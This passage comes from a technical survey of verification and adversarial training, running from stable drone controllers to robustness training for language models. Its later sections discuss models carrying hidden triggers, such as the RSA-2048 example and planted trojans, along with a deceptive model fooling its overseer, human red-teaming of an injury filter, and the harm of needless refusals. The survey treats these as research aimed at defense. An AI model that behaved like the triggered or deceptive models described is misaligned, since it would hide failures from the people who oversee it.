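ART reduced accuracy by about 6 percentage points both on the nine networks that needed no repair and on the other 36, so removing violations can't be the main cause of the loss. Loose bounds may have forced unnecessary changes, or retraining on random inputs may have reduced accuracy by itself. The repairs by Boetius and colleagues kept about 99.5% agreement, but they covered only φ2 and were evaluated on different test inputs.

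The self-correcting layer's 100% also doesn't show whether the layer gives good advice when it changes the network's choice, because none of the random test inputs led to such a change. Some corrections do require one. Property φ8, for example, permits only "clear of conflict" and "weak left", so the layer would have to replace a "strong right", and that would count as an error under these labels. The layer picks the new advice from the network's ranking of the permitted options, and the network may rank those badly at an input where its first choice was wrong.

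In another test, a network had to predict whether two vehicles would collide, and the specification listed 500 balls around chosen inputs. The original network was robust in 328 of them, ART made it robust in 481, and the self-correcting layer made it robust in all 500. ART's accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 99.9% for the other two. But the layer only checks whether an input lies in a listed ball and, if so, enforces the answer recorded for that ball, so it gives no protection outside those balls. Training might also improve the network's behaviour there.

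### Proving that a controller is stable

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines certified bounds, splitting and PGD in a method called CT-BaB. Branch-and-bound splits a problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. The results below come from the 2026 revision.

The property concerns a controller that should bring a system to a target state, such as a drone hovering at a fixed point. Training produces two functions together: the controller and a Lyapunov function V. The Lyapunov function acts as a kind of energy, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Let x be the current state, x⁺ the state one time step later, and B the box of states under study. The requirement is

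for every x in B, if V(x) < ρ then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B,

where ρ and κ are positive constants. With κ = 0.1, for example, V falls by at least 10% in every step. The next state then also has a V below ρ and lies in B, so the rule applies again. A rule about single steps therefore ensures that the system approaches the target from every state in B with V(x) < ρ. These states make up the stable region. The proof assumes that the equations used to compute x⁺ describe the real system correctly.

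The violation at x is

g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), r(x)),

where r(x) is the amount by which V(x⁺) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), if it does, plus the distance by which each coordinate of x⁺ lies outside B. This is the minimum rule for "or", because "if P then Q" means "not P or Q". Suppose ρ = 1, κ = 0.1, V(x) = 0.6 and V(x⁺) = 0.58, and x⁺ lies in B. The permitted value is 0.54, so r(x) = 0.04. Since ρ − V(x) is 0.4, g(x) is 0.04 and x is a counterexample.

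Bounding g over all of B at once gives what Shi and colleagues call extremely loose bounds. CT-BaB therefore covers B with small boxes and uses them as its training examples:

1. Divide B into a grid of tens of thousands of boxes.
2. For each box, compute a certified upper bound on g by linear bound propagation.
3. Run PGD for ten steps in each box to look for a high value of g.
4. Update both functions to reduce the positive bounds and the violations that PGD found.
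5. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box that still has a positive bound. Of all the inputs along which the box could be cut, choose the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.

The PGD term is meant to remove most counterexamples quickly, so that the rest of training can be spent making the property provable. Its weight is only 0.0001, compared with 1 for the certified bound, so most of the improvement probably comes from the bound. Unlike certified bounds, PGD can get stuck, as it can with DL2's loss, because g is flat wherever the rule holds with some margin inside the stable region.

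Unlike the preconditions in earlier sections, V(x) < ρ depends on the weights. Training could therefore satisfy the property by making V so large that hardly any states met the precondition. To prevent this, CT-BaB draws random states in B and measures the share with V(x) < ρ. If the share is too small, an extra loss term lowers V.

Some boxes may still have positive bounds after training, so the verifier α,β-CROWN splits them further and tries to complete the proof. It can start from the boxes produced in training instead of starting again from the whole of B.

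Shi and colleagues tested CT-BaB on several simulated systems. The largest was a quadrotor, or four-rotor drone, moving in a vertical plane. In the simpler setting, called state feedback, the controller receives the drone's true state, and the property has six inputs. In the output-feedback setting, the controller receives four laser distance readings, and a second network estimates the state. The property then has eight inputs, four for the state and four for the errors in the estimate. The table compares CT-BaB with a counterexample loop that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024, which uses PGD to search for counterexamples.

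| | State feedback, loop | State feedback, CT-BaB | Output feedback, loop | Output feedback, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.1 minutes | 1.5 hours | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Verification | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Total | 1.24 hours | 1.51 hours | 9.02 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Volume of the stable region | 3.29 | 54.39 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With output feedback, CT-BaB reduced verification time from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and made the stable region 164 times larger. Training took much longer, but the total time still fell for output feedback. It rose slightly for state feedback.

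The short verification times depend on reusing the boxes from training. Without them, verification took 144 seconds for state feedback and had not finished after 12 hours for output feedback. The comparison with the loop's 8.9 hours puts CT-BaB at a slight disadvantage, because its larger stable region is harder to verify.

The factor of 164 is a ratio of volumes in eight dimensions, so the stable region is on average only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction (the eighth root of 164). Based on the limits that Shi and colleagues list for the box B, the stable region fills about 0.1% of B for output feedback and 1% for state feedback. The property holds throughout B, but outside the stable region it holds only because V is at least ρ, so it guarantees nothing about what the drone does there.

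### Splitting and the number of inputs

Although the controller in the output-feedback experiment had only eight units in each hidden layer, the experiment began with 44,032 boxes and ended with about 20 million. Certified bounds proved the property in 94% of them, and α,β-CROWN examined another 2.7 billion pieces to complete the proof.

Halving a region once along every input shows why this doesn't extend to images.

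| Inputs | Example | Pieces after halving every input once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 32 |
| 8 | Quadrotor with output feedback | 256 |
| 784 | MNIST image | 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶ |

Even without images, a few extra inputs greatly increase the number of boxes. Twenty million boxes is about eight intervals along each of the quadrotor's eight inputs. With twelve inputs, eight intervals along each would give 69 billion. Splitting only where the bounds are loose avoids much of this work, but it helps less if the output depends on most of the inputs in most of the region.

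Verifiers for image networks usually split on ReLU units instead. They treat positive and non-positive inputs to a unit as separate cases, and the unit is linear in each. Most units may not need splitting in a small ball because their inputs keep the same sign. Many more units can change sign in a large region, and each one can double the number of cases. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on units during training to handle systems with more inputs, but they did not test it. SMiLE changes the network's structure so that the solver can ignore most of its units.

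### What verifiers can check in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The benchmarks included the small ACAS Xu networks and much larger image models, such as VGG16 and vision transformers, but a model's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can prove much about it.

The placings don't show how much each tool proved either, because a correct counterexample earned the same ten points as a proof. A wrong answer lost 150 points. The combined time limit for all the problems in a benchmark was six hours, less than the 8.9 hours that a single proof took for the older quadrotor controller.

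The competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0. Unlike the old version of the format, it can express linear relations between variables, such as the drone's sloping limits. It also lets a property use the same network more than once, which allows rules that compare a network's outputs for two inputs. The tools could handle most of the benchmarks in the new format.

Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples as well. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs missed their limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. One tool could prove the property while another reported the maximum as a counterexample within a tolerance of 0.0001. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the precondition exactly. A tool still received full points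 if only the output needed the tolerance, but its answer could no longer overrule a proof.

Such borderline cases arise because computers round numbers, whereas many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a proof may therefore apply to an idealised network instead of the program that runs. A network that satisfies its property by only 0.000001 could violate it after rounding. Training with a margin larger than the likely rounding error reduces this risk.

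## Properties of behaviour in language models

A developer may require that a language model never help with a dangerous request, or that it do only what its user has authorised when it works on a computer. Both requirements have the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))". In the first, P(x) means that x is a dangerous request, and Q(f(x)) means that the answer gives no real help with it. The quadrotor's stability rule has the same form, but it consists of equations in eight numbers, and nobody can write such equations for "dangerous" or "help".

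### Text has no small steps

Without a formula for P, a program can't compute limits for the inputs or project a point back onto the allowed set. It can't even reliably test whether a text belongs to that set. For example, a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix mentions a hazard but usually comes from someone who wants to stay safe.

Text is also discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a short gradient step produces a vector that matches no token, and projecting it onto the nearest token usually gives back the original one, as with a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 and 1. Searches over real text therefore swap tokens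 or rephrase sentences, which takes far more computation than PGD on an image.

Rules about scope are also difficult because Q depends on the user's instructions as well as the action. Deleting a folder may be what one user asked for but a serious violation of another's instructions. During a long task, the model's earlier actions also determine what it reads later, so nobody can list the inputs in advance.

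### The judge can be wrong

To check the postcondition, a person or another model must judge from the request and the answer whether the answer breaks the rule. Training then makes answers more likely to pass this judgement, which may be wrong. Even a proof that every answer passes would therefore not prove that every answer is harmless.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when violations are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 99% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of acceptable ones. Among a million answers, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999. About 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms, and training on them as counterexamples would mostly teach the model to avoid acceptable answers.

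The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets two conditions for a judge of catastrophic actions. The judge should have a reasonable chance of catching everything people would consider a catastrophe, and there should be a useful model that almost never triggers it. The center's researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to build such a judge.

A judge with a "reasonable chance" of catching a catastrophe is enough if it misses catastrophes at random. For example, if it catches half of them, an engineer can double the measured rate to estimate the true one. But if it misses a whole category, such as harm that appears only months later, training does nothing to prevent catastrophes of that kind.

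### Describing an input instead of writing it

Adversarial training can fail even with a perfect judge, because some inputs are too hard to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that nobody was known to have factored as of 2019. A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors, and badly from then on. Even an adversary that understood this rule perfectly couldn't produce the input, but someone might publish the factors after the model is in use.

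Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a class of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce an actual input. Training then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and the method is known as relaxed adversarial training. Honest mistakes and useless answers count as acceptable behaviour.

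The descriptions need some restriction. If the adversary could offer "all inputs on which the model misbehaves", it would defeat any model that had a single failure, however unlikely. Christiano's version restricts which descriptions are valid. Hubinger instead weights each description α by how often it applies:

penalty = P(α(x)) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x | α(x)),

where x is a random input from deployment. If a description fits 0.1% of inputs and the model misbehaves on 2% of those, the penalty is 0.00002, or 20 failures per million inputs.

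The penalty counts only the failures that fit one description, so it can't exceed the total failure rate but may be far below it. If the failures divide evenly among 1,000 unrelated descriptions, the largest penalty is a thousandth of the total failure rate.

Random testing gives little assurance about such rare failures. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably n times in training and will act m times in deployment. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is

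m / (m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable actions, the chance of a failure in the next million is therefore about one half. The formula also assumes that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if a model misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 and they first appear in deployment, because nobody knows them yet and so training inputs can't include them.

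The second probability in the penalty is harder to estimate, because nobody can write the input and run the model on it. Hubinger wants an overseer to estimate it by inspecting the model's internals. The overseer is a strengthened version of the same model, with people involved at least at first. If the model is deceptive, the overseer it produces might hide the deception, so he suggests that an older, trusted version could inspect the model instead. He expects success to depend heavily on how good the inspection tools are and whether a model can fool them.

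The Alignment Research Center has tried to calculate the probability of a bad input without finding one. One of its methods models the inputs as a normal distribution and passes the mean and spread through the model and the judge, layer by layer. This resembles interval bound propagation, but it gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed bound.

The estimates can be badly wrong when features of the input are correlated. Suppose the judge flags an action only if 20 features are active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If they always occur together, it is 1/100. In the center's experiments, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws extra samples where failures are more likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

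### A story filter trained against people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people to find actual failing inputs. A language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A filter then had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The filter was a 304-million-parameter classifier that scored each snippet (the three sentences and the continuation) for injury.

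The property required a snippet's score to exceed a threshold if people would call the snippet injurious. The judgement about meaning was therefore in the precondition, and the postcondition only compared the score with the threshold. This made training easier because the score has a gradient, whereas a judge's verdict on a generated text doesn't directly provide one.

The first filter learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed:

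1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand. They could submit one if they believed it was injurious and the filter scored it below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training snippets.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the team kept paraphrases that the filter accepted. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements. This gave another 4,904.

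The tool in the third round was close to a PGD search for text. It used the gradient with respect to each token's embedding to choose which tokens to highlight, and it sorted the replacements by how much they lowered the score. The contractor made sure that the snippet still described an injury, which replaced the projection step in PGD.

Other contractors labelled the snippets. They marked only 46% of the handwritten training snippets as injurious, although the writers were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious. They marked 62% of the tool-assisted snippets and 21% of the paraphrases as injurious. Using the intended labels would therefore have mislabelled thousands of snippets, at least by their judgement.

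Training made failures harder to find. The average time a contractor needed to find one rose from 13 minutes for the first filter to 26 minutes for the last with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures also seemed somewhat less severe to one researcher, who rated ten from each filter without knowing which filter they came from. But when members of the team attacked the filters with different tactics, they still found failures that directly described injury.

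On ordinary snippets, the filters performed almost identically. The table gives results for 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Training data | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 2 | 25.5% |
| + handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% |

The low number of misses comes mainly from the strict threshold, since the filter without adversarial training did as well as the others. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold near 0.002, about 25 times stricter than the 0.05 used to collect attacks. Even this test can't show very high reliability, because with 2 misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence.

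The strict threshold rejected 50% to 60% of the story model's proposed continuations, so the model had to generate two or more, on average, for each one accepted. Raters hardly noticed a difference in quality, because a story can continue in many harmless ways. But a person whose harmless question is refused gets no alternative answer. Ziegler and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

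### Moving the search into the embeddings

People find only a few failures per hour, and automatic searches over tokens are too slow to repeat at every training step. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, search over embeddings instead, which takes orders of magnitude less computation. Let E(x) be the list of token vectors for a dangerous request x, and let ŷ be a harmful answer written in advance. In the notation of *MixAT* (2025), the search solves

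maximise over δ: log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The perturbation δ enters just after the embedding table, before the model's first layer, and the perturbed vectors don't have to match any tokens. PGD can therefore take small steps and project onto an ordinary ε-ball.

This restores most of the setup that ordinary PGD training uses. The dangerous request is the data point, and the required behaviour is the same throughout the ball, just as the label is the same throughout a ball around an image. The ball extends equally in all directions, including those that no rephrasing would take, whereas the boxes around sentence embeddings enclose actual rephrasings.

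Xhonneux and colleagues propose two training methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses two losses, one that makes the model robust to requests with shifted embeddings and an ordinary loss on useful conversations. CAPO adapts a method for training on preferences between answers and needs no separate data on useful conversations. They report that robustness to shifted embeddings can extend to attacks made of real text.

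The fixed answer ŷ replaces the judge during the search, which makes the objective differentiable but also narrower. Suppose the model gives each of the 20 tokens in ŷ a probability of 0.8, given the tokens before it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, even though the model may be very likely to give the same help in slightly different words. A low probability for ŷ is therefore weak evidence that the model won't help, so testing still needs a judge that evaluates complete answers.

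### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into earlier layers f, which turn an input into a list of internal activations, and later layers g, which turn the activations into an output. The objective is

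minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is where δ is applied. If f is just the embedding table, this becomes embedding-space training. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations only to prepare the model for inputs that its developers failed to foresee, and don't assume that an attacker can reach the hidden layer.

Choosing ε is harder for activations than for images, because a distance between activations has no obvious meaning to a person. Casper and colleagues trained with several values and compared the trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. They chose the layer similarly, using a relatively early one for language models, such as the third of 24 layers in a text classifier.

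Activations also differ in scale. If one usually varies by 0.1 and another by 10, a shift of 1 is large for the first and small for the second. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that corrects for this but found no clear difference in the results. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the lowest and highest unperturbed values across all neurons in the batch. Because all neurons share this range, it limits the second activation far more than the first, which can still take values it would never reach unperturbed.

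The original form of latent adversarial training searches for perturbations that maximise the ordinary loss, which may make a language model produce nonsense rather than harmful help. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. This brings the loss closer to the desired property, as long as the developers know which behaviours to target.

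### Which prompts does an internal ball stand for?

The argument for perturbing activations is that many different prompts may have the same internal effect. Suppose a single hidden value h measures how dangerous a request seems, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever h is at least 0.5. A plainly worded dangerous request gives h = 0.8. A translation, a role-play and an elaborate rephrasing of it share almost no tokens, but each lowers h to 0.45, so the model complies. Training on the plain request with ε = 0.4 requires a refusal for every h from 0.4 to 1.2, which covers all three versions even though none of them is in the training data.

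Treating danger as a single number inside a network is a simplification, but the idea has some support. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites several studies in which changing a model's hidden representations steered its output.

The ball can still miss internal states that real prompts produce. If an encoded version of the request gives h = 0.1, training with ε = 0.4 does not cover it. Raising ε to 0.7 would cover it, but the ball would then contain the states of many harmless requests. Even with ε = 0.4, a question about how to treat an overdose might give h = 0.42, which is inside the ball, and a model whose later layers received only h would refuse to answer. Balls in pixel space have the same conflict between missing relevant inputs and including irrelevant ones.

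The ball also includes states that no prompt produces. Suppose the earlier layers turn one input x into two activations, (x, x). All the reachable states then lie on a diagonal line, while a ball around (0.5, 0.5) under the maximum norm is a square. The state (0.6, 0.4) lies in the ball of radius 0.1, but no input produces it. With text prompts of a given length, a model can reach only finitely many states, so even more of the ball is unreachable. Training may therefore change the model to correct failures that no prompt could cause.

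Casper and colleagues see a possible advantage in these extra states, because the search can use them to trigger a failure without finding the prompt that causes it. In the RSA-2048 example, a δ added after the model has checked the factors can imitate a successful check, and training can correct the behaviour that follows. If δ is added before the check, the search still has to encode the correct factors, which is as hard as factoring the number. Whether the search can find the failure may therefore depend on the layer where δ is added.

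Relaxed adversarial training has a similar trade-off. The adversary can use a description or an internal state to represent inputs that nobody can write, but it must not have too much freedom. With a large enough perturbation δ to the internal state near the output, it could force almost any answer from any model, including one that would always refuse the real request.

### Unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues tested whether training on activations (latent training) helps against attacks that the training didn't include. They compared it with standard adversarial training, measuring the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. The improvement was 68% greater with latent training for an image classifier tested on 18 unseen types of attack, but only 1.1% greater for a text classifier.

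The text experiment is more relevant to language models. It used the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, and the test attacks were snippets that people had written. The "ordinary" training perturbed the embeddings, so the comparison shows a very small advantage for perturbing the third layer instead.

Even this small advantage may be overstated. Casper and colleagues chose the layer for latent training partly by looking at robust performance, while embedding training had no such choice. The curves also show the best results from many training runs, but a developer can't use an unforeseen attack to choose the best run.

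Adversarial training can also make networks less robust. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output, and then trained the networks on clean data. In some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more likely to respond to its trojan. In the image experiments, most networks trained on pixel balls became less robust to the unseen attacks.

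Later work gives some reason to expect robustness to carry over from embeddings to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified language model built from linear operations. It proves a bound on how badly the model can perform under attacks on its original inputs, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. The bound doesn't establish how large the radius can be before the model responds worse to harmless requests. The paper also adds a new term to the training loss and tests the method on six real language models against six common attacks.

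*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related result about attacks that append text to a request. Training on appended texts of one length protects against texts whose length grows with the square of the training length. Going from 20 to 40 tokens in training would then quadruple the length covered. This is useful against that type of attack, but it doesn't show that the model would resist a rephrased or translated request.

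*MixAT* adds real text attacks to embedding-space training. According to the same summary, this improves on purely continuous training and takes about as long to run. The gain suggests that the embedding ball misses some of what real attacks do. A mixture can include more kinds of change, but developers still have to think of each kind of text attack they add.

### Needless refusals

A model that refuses every request never helps with a dangerous one, so robustness to attacks has to be measured together with usefulness. This is why CAT has a second loss. However, training on conversations about recipes or holiday plans does little to stop a model from refusing a nurse's question about overdoses, because the internal states these conversations produce in the model are probably far from those produced by dangerous requests. Training and testing need harmless requests that resemble dangerous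 ones, labelled by a judge that can tell them apart.

Even a low rate of needless refusals affects many people when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and training makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests, the model refuses about 100 more harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. A test set with equal numbers of both would hide this, since the model would refuse only one more harmless request for every 100 dangerous ones.

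Comparing two training methods at a single setting can also mislead, since one model may appear more robust only because it refuses more often. Casper and colleagues avoid this problem for their measures of ordinary performance by using trade-off curves. For a language model, the corresponding curve would plot successful attacks against refusals of harmless but similar requests as the perturbation size ε changes. The judge's errors affect both axes because it determines which answers count as help and which requests deserved a refusal.
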